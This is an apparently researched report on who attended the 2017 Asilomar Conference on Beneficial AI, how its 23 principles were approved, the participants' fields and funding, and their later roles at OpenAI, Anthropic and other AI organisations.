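# Who Attended the 2017 Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI, and Who Was Represented

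## What was the conference, and how do we know who was there?

The Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI was a private meeting about the future of artificial intelligence, held from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, on the central California coast. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, organised the meeting. FLI works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Roughly 150 people took part, among them AI researchers, technology executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers. The meeting's best-known product is the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements on how to develop and use AI.

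In 1975, about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met at the same venue to agree on safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) treat the 2017 conference as a flawed descendant of the 1975 meeting.

FLI called the conference a sequel to the one it held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, which brought AI builders together with experts in economics, law and ethics. The group photo in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) has 79 names under it, about half as many as the Asilomar photo. A programme of research grants followed, and by 2017 FLI was funding 37 teams, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018).

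The 2017 event had two parts because of those grants. The first was a mostly technical workshop for grant-winners, which opened with a reception on the evening of 3 January and held talks on 4 and 5 January. Grant-winners presented work on value learning (getting a machine to infer what people want) and verification (proving that a system will behave as specified), and a "red-team" panel discussed what could go wrong with human-level AI. The main conference opened with another reception on the evening of 5 January. Its sessions covered economics on Friday, human-level AI and then superintelligence on Saturday, and law, policy and ethics on Sunday morning. Some accounts treat the two parts as a single five-day conference, which affects the count of attendees.

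The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences, including this one, as "invite-only" in a short note on its website, *Asilomar AI Principles*. Scott Siskind, a guest who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, recalls in his post *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* that he tried to decline his invitation, saying he knew nothing about programming. By his account, the organisers answered that they wanted people from diverse fields and that his ignorance was no obstacle.

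The guests also accepted a custom of discretion. In Puerto Rico, FLI had kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. At Asilomar it used a looser arrangement jokingly called "FrieNDA", a blend of "friend" and "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). The organisers of ORD Camp, an informal gathering with the same custom, describe it as a courtesy in which participants treat what they hear in confidence as if a non-disclosure agreement covered it. FLI posted videos and slides only where the speaker approved. Most speakers did, so what people said on stage is well documented. But Siskind gives only general impressions and few names from the breakout sessions, where participants argued over the principles, because the conference policy discouraged reports of who said what.

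### How the participants approved the principles

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), gives the fullest description of how the Asilomar principles were written. Before the meeting, FLI's staff read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and condensed the views in them into a draft list. They then surveyed the people who were coming, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added some principles, reworded others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. Finally, FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

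Siskind describes the small groups at a lunch session, where each table had to discuss the wording of the principles and decide what it could support. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated Siskind's table and calmly led it to agreement. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes and others became emotionally invested, and his girlfriend reported that people at some tables nearly came to blows. Siskind thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", which may help explain why so many of them met such a high threshold.

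The 90% figure comes only from FLI, and FLI's description of the procedure omits the number of people who answered the final survey. FLI's annual report puts attendance at 146. If everyone answered, a principle needed 132 supporters. If half of them answered, it needed only 66, which is fewer than half of attendees.

The threshold also applied to each principle separately, so meeting it did not mean that 90% of participants supported the whole list. Fourteen dissenters on each of the 23 principles would make 322 rejections, or more than two for every person present. In the extreme case, every participant could have rejected at least one principle, though nothing suggests that this happened.

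Support could also be grudging. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that he agreed with the principle against assuming upper limits on future AI, but that it bothered him. He read it as hinting that superhuman AI was close, and he thought job loss was a much bigger worry.

### Counting the participants

The participants posed for a group photo at the end of the first morning, Friday 6 January. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) includes the photo, the full schedule and a caption that names nearly everyone, row by row. Ariel Conn worked for FLI and was one of the conference's local organisers. The caption ends with a line for people "Not in photo". From here on, "photo list" means the whole caption, including that line.

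In the photo, the standing row has 82 names and one question mark, for a person FLI could not identify. The seated row has 58 names. Another 16 attendees missed the photo, which brings the total to 156 names.

We can check the photo list against the programme. Fifty-one people appear on the main conference schedule and 35 on the workshop schedule. Eleven are on both, so 75 different people had a talk or a panel during the five days. FLI spelled some names in two ways (Victoria and Viktoriya Krakovna, Heather Roff and Heather Roff-Perkins), but once these are matched, 73 of the 75 are on the photo list. The exceptions are Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati.

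| Group | Names | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in the photo | 82 | 82 |
| Seated in the photo | 58 | 140 |
| "Not in photo" | 16 | 156 |
| On the programme only: Hassabis | 1 | 157 |
| On the programme only: Kambhampati | 1 | 158 |

There is strong evidence that Hassabis attended. He had a talk and two panels on the Saturday. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) names him among the speakers in the video of the superintelligence panel. *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz also names him as an attendee, along with Elon Musk and three others, in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). Hassabis may have arrived after Friday's photo. Musk also missed the photo and spoke on Saturday, but FLI included him on the "Not in photo" line. It seems to have left Hassabis off by mistake.

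The only evidence that Kambhampati attended is the programme, which lists him on a policy panel on the Sunday morning. He was a natural choice, since he was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the largest organisation in the field, as his employer, Arizona State University, notes in *Potential world-changing impacts of artificial intelligence raise promising possibilities and societal challenges* (2017). Panellists do sometimes drop out, but he probably attended. He could be the person marked with a question mark in the standing row, so if both men came, the head count is 158 or 159.

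Helping to prepare the conference is even weaker evidence of attendance. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was on the scientific organising committee, but he is on neither the photo list nor the programme, so there is no good reason to count him as present.

The other 83 people on the photo list had no slot on either schedule, so the caption is the main evidence that they attended. Other sources confirm only some of them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) confirms that the centre's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was there. IIIM's *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017) confirms the same of Kristinn Thórisson, who directed that Icelandic research institute. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin recalled that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the actor Joseph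 Gordon-Levitt and Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, were there. Siskind shared a car from the airport with the inventor of Ethereum, who must be Vitalik Buterin. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reports only that "several" of its staff attended. Everyone whom these accounts name as a participant is on the photo list, except Hassabis.

So the list seems reliable about the people it includes, but it is less certain to include everybody. If FLI could forget one of the most prominent speakers, it could also have forgotten someone who never went on stage and missed the photo, and checking the programme would not reveal that omission.

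### Why the published totals differ

FLI's annual report gives 146 attendees, ten fewer than FLI's photo list. IIIM, whose director attended, gives 150, which is evidently rounded. Other accounts say "more than 100", which is correct but imprecise.

FLI has not explained the difference between 146 and 156. A count of guests might leave out the nine local organisers, who are all on the photo list, and that would bring 156 down to 147. Some people may also have come only for the workshop. Fuxin Li, a grant-winner from Oregon State University, spoke on the Thursday but missed Friday's photo and had no part in the main programme. It is also unclear whether FLI counted companions as attendees, even those who, like Siskind's girlfriend, evidently joined in the debate on the principles. The discrepancy doesn't matter for most purposes, since twelve people in 158 could shift the share of any one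 profession by only a few percentage points, and "about 150" is a fair summary.

Blue and Hogan write that "over 1000 participants" attended, which is wrong. The photo shows 141 people, and Metz places the superintelligence panel in a small auditorium. The mistake probably comes from the number of signatures. FLI's annual report has a page summing up the year in numbers, which prints the conference's 146 participants close to the 1,273 AI researchers who had signed the principles. The error barely affects the article's main complaint, which concerns a closed meeting of experts, because a gathering of 150 fits that complaint better than one of a thousand would.

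### Attending and signing

After the conference, FLI put the principles online as an open letter that anyone could sign. The physicist Stephen Hawking signed it, and descriptions of the principles often mention him alongside Musk. He is not on the photo list or the programme, and nothing indicates that he was at Asilomar.

The signatories outnumbered the participants almost at once. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported more than 1,500 by 31 January 2017, and IIIM more than 2,000 soon afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the page that carries the letter, now gives a total of 5,720 at the top and an older, lower count further down. The higher figure matches the California Legislature's resolution on the principles, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), which divides the signatories into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers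 and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia". That description of the second group is generous, since FLI calls them "others" and the form on its website is open to the public. Even if every participant had signed, they would make up less than 3% of the total.

Attendance also doesn't prove that someone signed the principles or agreed with them. The final survey at Asilomar produced percentages, with no public record of how any individual answered. The evidence for a person's view of a given principle therefore has to be a signature or the person's own words, and even people who signed could have reservations. Lin told Conn in an interview that he signed because he saw the list as a useful consolidation of principles that other groups had already published. But he worried about two of the principles, on the goal of research and on shared benefit, because they assumed a consequentialist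 view of ethics, which judges actions by their results.

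## Which fields, companies and institutions did the participants come from?

Most of the participants worked for universities, technology companies or existential-risk organisations (institutes and funders concerned with threats to humanity's survival). The 51 speakers at the main conference are the easiest to classify because the schedule Conn published lists affiliations for all but four of them.

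### The speakers by affiliation

The table uses the printed affiliations. Its first row includes two non-profit labs, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, because their staff did much the same work as company researchers. Speakers with both a company post and another post are in a separate row. Anyone with posts at both a university and an existential-risk organisation counts under the organisation.

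| Affiliation | Speakers | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and AI labs | 15 | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei (OpenAI); Guru Banavar (IBM); Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute); Tom Gruber (Apple); Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind); Reid Hoffman (LinkedIn); Ray Kurzweil, Peter Norvig, Eric Schmidt, Kent Walker (Google); Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX); Andrew Ng (Baidu) |
| A company and another post | 4 | Kate Crawford (Microsoft, MIT); Viktoriya Krakovna (DeepMind, FLI); Yann LeCun (Facebook, NYU); Francesca Rossi (IBM, Padua) |
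| Universities | 17 | Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Boden, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ryan Calo, David Chalmers, Anca Dragan, Stefano Ermon, Subbarao Kambhampati, Andrew McAfee, Heather Roff, Daniela Rus, Stuart Russell, Jeffrey Sachs, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Bart Selman, Moshe Vardi, Wendell Wallach |
| Existential-risk organisations | 7 | Nick Bostrom, Richard Mallah, Huw Price, Martin Rees, Nate Soares, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark |
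| Government and the UN | 2 | Irakli Beridze, Jason Matheny |
| Rights groups | 2 | Steve Goose, Anthony Romero |
| Other | 4 | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Sam Harris, Daniel Kahneman, Matt Scherer |

A few of these placements are debatable. The listing for Tegmark's welcome speech gives no affiliation, so he could count under MIT or FLI. Price appears under Cambridge and its Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is not strictly an existential-risk organisation, but he also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Schmidhuber's Swiss AI Lab counts as a university here because of its academic ties.

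Whether industry or academia had more speakers depends on how you count people with two posts. If all four people in the second row count as company staff, industry leads by 19 to 17. If everyone with a university post counts as an academic, LeCun, Crawford and Rossi move from industry to academia, and Bostrom, Price, Rees and Tegmark move there from the existential-risk organisations. That makes 24 academics, nearly half of all speakers, and leaves three speakers from the existential-risk organisations. Those organisations could have at most eight, and only if Krakovna counted under FLI instead of DeepMind. Government, the UN and the rights groups have four speakers in total under any of these rules.

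At the grant-winners' workshop, by contrast, only five of the 35 people on the schedule were listed with a company or AI lab: Amodei, Paul Christiano and Catherine Olsson of OpenAI, Rossi of IBM, and Jan Leike, who was at both DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The executives spoke only at the main conference. Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, spoke at both the workshop and the main conference. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), he said it was exciting to see "serious technical research into AI safety issues" at the workshop.

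### Alphabet and the other companies

Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, had eight of the 51 speakers. All three founders of DeepMind spoke (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman), as did Krakovna, a safety researcher there. The other four were Norvig, Google's director of research; Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who was a director of engineering at Google; Schmidt, Alphabet's executive chairman; and Walker, Google's general counsel. At least one of the eight was on stage in every session.

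No other company had nearly as many speakers. IBM and OpenAI had two each. Microsoft had one, Crawford, or two if Hoffman counts, since Microsoft had bought LinkedIn a month earlier. Facebook, Apple and Baidu had one each. Amazon had none, although Neil Lawrence, who led its research in Cambridge, attended.

At least seven more people from Alphabet came without speaking at the main conference, including Larry Page, the chief executive, and Leike. The booklet of biographies that accompanies Conn's schedule adds Nancy Chang, a language researcher at Google, and four people with less technical jobs. Tim Hwang coordinated Google's public policy on AI, Verity Harding managed public policy at DeepMind, Sean Legassick was a policy adviser there, and Kareem Ayoub was Suleyman's assistant. In total, at least 15 of the 158 likely attendees came from Alphabet.

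OpenAI was barely a year old, and at least seven of its people attended. Besides Altman, Amodei and Olsson, they were Ilya Sutskever, its research director; Ian Goodfellow, who invented generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other; Jack Clark, who ran strategy and communications; and Christiano, who was joining that month. Altman's main job was still president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. Musk had co-founded OpenAI with Altman, but the programme listed him under Tesla and SpaceX.

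### The wider guest list

The photo list gives names without jobs, so sorting it takes more guesswork, but the main groups are clear enough.

The AI researchers included some of the best-known people in the field. Bengio ran a large academic laboratory in Montreal, and LeCun directed AI research at Facebook. Both were pioneers of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Russell and Norvig had written the standard AI textbook together. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta was a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Besides Kambhampati, the current and past leaders of professional bodies included Thomas Dietterich, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The researchers also included a graduate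 student, Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot learning at Berkeley.

About thirty people came from existential-risk organisations. Nine were FLI's local organisers. Nine held posts at the Future of Humanity Institute, including its director, Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought the subject to a wide audience. Five came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, including Soares, its executive director, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) sent its director and reported that all three of its founders spoke. The last three people worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder. Krakovna and Leike belong to this group as well as to Alphabet.

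The figure would be a little higher if it included people from neighbouring organisations, such as Sebastian Farquhar of the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford think tank. Without the organisers from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), it would be 21. On the broader count, this group made up about a fifth of the people present but only a seventh of the speakers. The group is also easy to miss in the publicity. Of the eleven attendees named in FLI's annual report, only Bostrom came from an existential-risk organisation, and the report calls him a philosopher.

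Few of the participants were economists. Brynjolfsson directed MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. He and McAfee, a management researcher, had written *The Second Machine Age*, a bestseller on technology and work. Sachs was an economist at Columbia. Kahneman had a Nobel Prize in economics but was a psychologist by training. Siskind reported on Slate Star Codex that most of the economists at Asilomar believed machines were already putting people out of work. After a friend warned him that economists who go to AI conferences might be a biased sample, he looked up a survey of leading economists, who were less certain but leaned the same way.

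There were more philosophers. Chalmers, of NYU, was known for his work on consciousness, and Price worked at Cambridge. Boden, a cognitive scientist at Sussex with a degree in philosophy, had written a history of her field. Others, including Wallach at Yale and Patrick Lin at California Polytechnic State University, studied ethics. The "Harvard philosophy professor" who moderated Siskind's table was probably Joshua Greene, as one of the blog's readers worked out, though Greene was a professor of psychology who studied moral judgement.

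The lawyers came from different parts of the profession. Calo taught at the University of Washington and wrote about robots and drones. Scherer studied how to manage the public risks of AI. Walker was an in-house lawyer for a company. Firth-Butterfield taught law part-time in Texas and ran AI-Austin, a non-profit. Siskind noticed that many of the lawyers and political scientists worked on autonomous weapons and some were thinking about an arms race in AI itself.

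Only two serving officials spoke. Matheny directed IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. Beridze worked for the UN's crime and justice research institute, where he had set up a centre on AI and robotics. He had previously worked for the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, so he may well be the "UN chemical weapons inspector" who shared Siskind's car from the airport. Angela Kane, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament until 2015, attended but did not speak.

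Some guests had no obvious connection with AI. At least four were physicists or astronomers: Rees, Lawrence Krauss, and FLI co-founders Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Nicolas Berggruen was chairman of the Berggruen Institute, which works on political and cultural questions, and Craig Calhoun was its president. ShaoLan Hsueh had created a popular method for learning Chinese. Joseph Gordon-Levitt had a professional interest in AI, since he was developing an animated series about whether a machine could beat a human at electoral politics.

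### Who spoke about what

The main conference had five three-hour sessions. The next table sorts each session's speakers by the same rule as before. Six people spoke in two sessions, so the rows add up to 57.

| Session | Speakers | Companies and labs | Company and another post | Universities | Existential risk | Government, UN and rights groups | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday morning: opening talks | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
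| Friday afternoon: economics | 10 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Saturday morning: human-level AI | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturday afternoon: superintelligence | 15 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sunday morning: law, policy and ethics | 17 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The economics session was about how automation could make people richer without leaving them short of income or purpose. Half of its speakers worked for technology companies. Ng, Suleyman, Norvig and the computer scientists Rus and Vardi discussed how AI was changing work. Schmidt and Hoffman then joined McAfee and Sachs for a panel on the wider economy. The day ended with a conversation with Kahneman about what makes people happy.

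Most of the speakers in the Saturday morning session built AI systems or ran organisations that did. Six of the nine had a post at a company or lab. Hassabis, Kurzweil and LeCun gave talks on whether and how human-level AI would arrive. Nobody from an existential-risk organisation took part in the session.

Four of the seven existential-risk speakers appeared that afternoon, which was about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. After talks by Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn, nine people discussed what might happen if human-level AI were built: Musk, Hassabis, Kurzweil, Russell, Selman, Chalmers, Bostrom, Tallinn and Harris, a neuroscientist and podcast host. Tegmark moderated. The January newsletter of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) list the same names. All nine panellists and the moderator were men. Their employers were more varied,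 and only two of the nine worked for existential-risk organisations. The panel's video had over 300,000 views by the time of FLI's annual report, so many people probably know the conference mainly through this panel.

A second panel of six discussed technical safety research. It included Krakovna, the only woman on stage that afternoon. According to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), LeCun joined in with a "back-and-forth", although he was not on the panel.

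All four speakers from government, the UN and the rights groups spoke only on Sunday, the last morning, when they shared a panel on policy and governance with Rees, Roff and Kambhampati. Goose ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch and had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Romero led the American Civil Liberties Union. A panel on law followed, with Crawford, Scherer, Calo, Walker and Altman, and then one on ethics with Firth-Butterfield, Wallach, Rossi, Price and Boden. Speakers mostly sat on panels in their own specialities, and specialists in law and rights were not on the panels about advanced AI, though they could have debated it in the breakout sessions.

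### How participants saw the mix

Lin thought the people were the best part of the conference. He told Conn that he had never been to an AI conference with so many leading figures from different fields. Sachs and Romero were two of his favourite speakers because people like them did not usually take part in discussions of AI. He also thought Gordon-Levitt's presence mattered, because films shape how people think about AI and Hollywood is perhaps America's greatest source of "soft power", the ability to influence other countries by persuasion.

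Lin also saw a difficulty in this mix of participants. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes his remark to the news site Gizmodo that they were setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity". He told Conn that architects and lawyers need training and licences, but anyone who can program can work on AI, so it is hard to say whom a professional code would bind. If he was right, the participants could not have committed the field to anything, even if every famous AI researcher had attended.

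Siskind called the conference partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research", a subject that some researchers had been embarrassed to admit interested them. By his account, the organisers offered several days on respectable topics such as unemployment and biased algorithms, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle, so that sceptics could tell their friends they had come for the other sessions. Once there, they heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo and saw the audience applaud. In his view, everyone left believing that everyone else valued the research, whether or not that was true.

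This is a guest's partly humorous guess at the organisers' motives, but it fits the programme fairly well. Superintelligence had one session out of five, between economics and law. The topic was not well hidden, though, because the session on human-level AI took up all of Saturday morning. Etzioni, a sceptic who ran the Allen Institute and spoke that morning, still disliked discussions of superintelligence after hearing the case for safety research. Metz quotes him in *Wired* calling them "a distraction from what's real".

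## How were the participants connected, and what did they go on to lead?

Many participants had ties to one another before Asilomar. Some had founded organisations or written books together, and at least 25 had research grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Several now run the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### Who organised and paid for the conference

Conn lists a scientific organising committee of seven: Erik Brynjolfsson and Max Tegmark of MIT, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, Francesca Rossi of Padua and IBM, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Bart Selman of Cornell. Five were computer scientists, and only Tegmark ran an existential-risk organisation. Horvitz and Selman had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI that met at Asilomar in 2009. Conn does not explain who made the final decisions on invitations, but the seven could have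 contacted most of the leading figures in AI by personal email.

The conference was sponsored by Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. Every sponsor attended or had a senior person present. Musk spoke, as did Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Tamas is in the seated row of the group photo. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, attended but did not speak. Tomaso Poggio, who directed the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, also attended. Conn does not say how much each sponsor gave, so one of them may have paid for most of the conference.

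Musk and Tallinn were also linked to the largest group of company guests, because both had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014.

### The grants

Musk attended FLI's Puerto Rico meeting in early January 2015. Within two weeks he had given FLI $10 million for a research programme "aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity" (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). Most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to CSER (2015), whose advisers included Musk.

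In July 2015, FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy recommended $1,186,000 for the round, so about $5.8 million, or five-sixths, came from Musk.

The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports that the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER jointly received £1 million. This was roughly eight times the average award of about $190,000. Tallinn had co-founded CSER as well as FLI, which made the award.

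At the grant-winners' workshop, 25 people gave 26 talks about their grants (Paul Christiano gave two). All 25 are on the photo list, so they made up about a sixth of the people at Asilomar. Grant holders' full share may be higher, because some could have attended without giving a talk. Eight of the 25 also spoke at the main conference: Nick Bostrom, Stefano Ermon, Heather Roff, Moshe Vardi, Wendell Wallach, Rossi, Russell and Selman. The last three were also on the organising committee, so nearly half of its members had research money from FLI.

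The participants were less independent of the organisers than a count by employer would suggest. Russell would be counted as a Berkeley professor, but he and the other grant-winners had received FLI grants funded partly by Musk's donation. FLI was open about this, and the programme labels the grant-winners' talks.

### The OpenAI group

OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists 52 staff, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), so its seven participants at Asilomar made up more than a tenth of the organisation. Musk, who co-chaired its board with Altman, also attended.

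OpenAI's founders had been working together for more than a year. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show Altman first suggesting a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in May 2015. By November he was planning a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked Musk how much to offer Goodfellow, who was then at Google.

The emails repeatedly express fear of DeepMind. In December 2016 Musk told associates that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI might not catch up. A month later he was on a panel at Asilomar with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder.

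The emails also make Scott Siskind's invitation less surprising. He may have known nothing about programming, but at least two of the leading AI researchers at Asilomar had read his writing. In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk to object to OpenAI's enthusiasm for open-source AI and linked to a post on Siskind's blog. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, who replied with his thoughts on the post.

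Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI were partly personal. In March 2017, two months after the conference, it recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. When explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

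### Participants on OpenAI's board

Nine Asilomar participants have sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit. Most of the dates below come from Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which is based on tax filings and archived web pages.

| Participant | Position in January 2017 | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Y Combinator; co-chair of OpenAI | 2015 to November 2023; returned in 2024 |
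| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX; co-chair of OpenAI | 2015 to February 2018 |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | By the end of 2017, to November 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | March 2017 to autumn 2021 |
| Reid Hoffman | LinkedIn | March 2018 to January 2023 |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | By the end of 2018, to November 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Technology investor | By the end of 2020, to March 2023 |
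| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy | September 2021 to November 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | From September 2026 |

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members at the time had been at Asilomar: Altman, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner. Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, had not. Three of the four directors who removed Altman had been at the conference with him. He returned as chief executive within days. The participants' share of the board had been larger at the end of 2020, when they held six of the eight seats.

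Some of these directors had an obvious route to the board. Hoffman was already a donor, and OpenAI (2018) announced that he was "significantly increasing his contribution" shortly before he joined. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take over his seat. A commenter on Loeber's post objects that the agreement behind the seat lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not imposed her. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment, she was director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Jason Matheny, another Asilomar speaker, had founded. Loeber found no source for how McCauley joined.

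Christiano is the latest to join. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit. According to the more precise announcement by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, he is a director of the foundation, a member of its safety and security committee, and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

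### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said the reason was a possible conflict with Tesla's work on AI, while Loeber cites press reports that the other leaders had rejected Musk's bid to take over. Musk later sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had betrayed the charitable purpose of the $38 million he gave in the early years.

The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Russell appeared as an expert witness for Musk, at $5,000 an hour according to SecurityWeek. On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that they deliberated for less than two hours. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon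 Musk* (2026). It did not settle whether OpenAI had broken any promise to Musk. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested that he would struggle because whether he had met the deadline was a question of fact, Fortune (2026) reported.

None of the exhibits that The Verge describes seems to mention Asilomar. The closest any comes is an email exchange from December 2018, in which Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at 0% unless it changed dramatically. Altman asked to discuss it in person, and they agreed to meet in Puerto Rico later that week. FLI's next big conference, Beneficial AGI 2019, opened in Puerto Rico on 2 January, so both were probably going to it.

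### Where the participants are now

The next table gives the main posts of eleven prominent participants. Recent sources confirm the first seven participants' posts as of 2026. The last four took up the posts listed between 2022 and 2025.

| Participant | January 2017 | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Researcher, OpenAI | Chief executive, Anthropic |
| Jack Clark | Strategy and communications, OpenAI | Co-founder and head of public benefit, Anthropic |
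| Sam Altman | President, Y Combinator | Chief executive, OpenAI |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, DeepMind | Chair, Google DeepMind |
| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX | Tesla and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI |
| Anca Dragan | Professor, Berkeley | Vice-president for AI safety and alignment, Google |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher, OpenAI | Senior adviser, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation; director, OpenAI Foundation |
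| Ilya Sutskever | Research director, OpenAI | Co-founder, Safe Superintelligence (2024) |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Montreal | Founder of LawZero, a safety non-profit (2025) |
| Jason Matheny | Director, IARPA | President, the RAND research institute (2022) |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder, DeepMind | Head of Microsoft AI (2024) |

Hassabis's title may have changed recently. The Verge called him chief executive in the spring, but a photo caption in *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) calls him chair.

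Amodei and Clark founded Anthropic with several other people from OpenAI in 2021, and at least three more participants have joined it: Karnofsky, Olsson and Jan Leike. Google has kept or hired others. A copy of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a public statement by employees of AI companies, includes at least eight people who were at Asilomar. Amodei, Clark, Leike and Olsson signed as employees of Anthropic, and Dragan, Viktoriya Krakovna, Sebastian Farquhar and János Kramár as employees of Google. Krakovna and Kramár had been local organisers of the conference.

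In September 2026, four months after the verdict, old opponents Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call to slow AI development, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

### Did the organisers pick a network or create one?

Perhaps the organisers were good at identifying people who were already influential and would have risen just as far without attending. Or the meeting may have introduced people who went on to hire, fund and advise one another.

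Most of the evidence that can be dated favours selection, meaning that participants were already prominent or connected before the conference. Hassabis, Altman and Musk were already running important organisations. OpenAI's founders had been emailing each other since 2015, and Karnofsky already knew his housemates. His organisation's grant to OpenAI came soon enough after the conference to suggest a link, but OpenAI had made the first approach, and office visits and talks with other organisations followed. This process probably took longer than the two months between the conference and the grant.

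Missing the conference evidently did not keep people out of the leadership of OpenAI or Anthropic, which is further evidence for selection. Brockman, who became OpenAI's president, is not on the photo list. Neither are Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, who founded Anthropic with Amodei and Clark.

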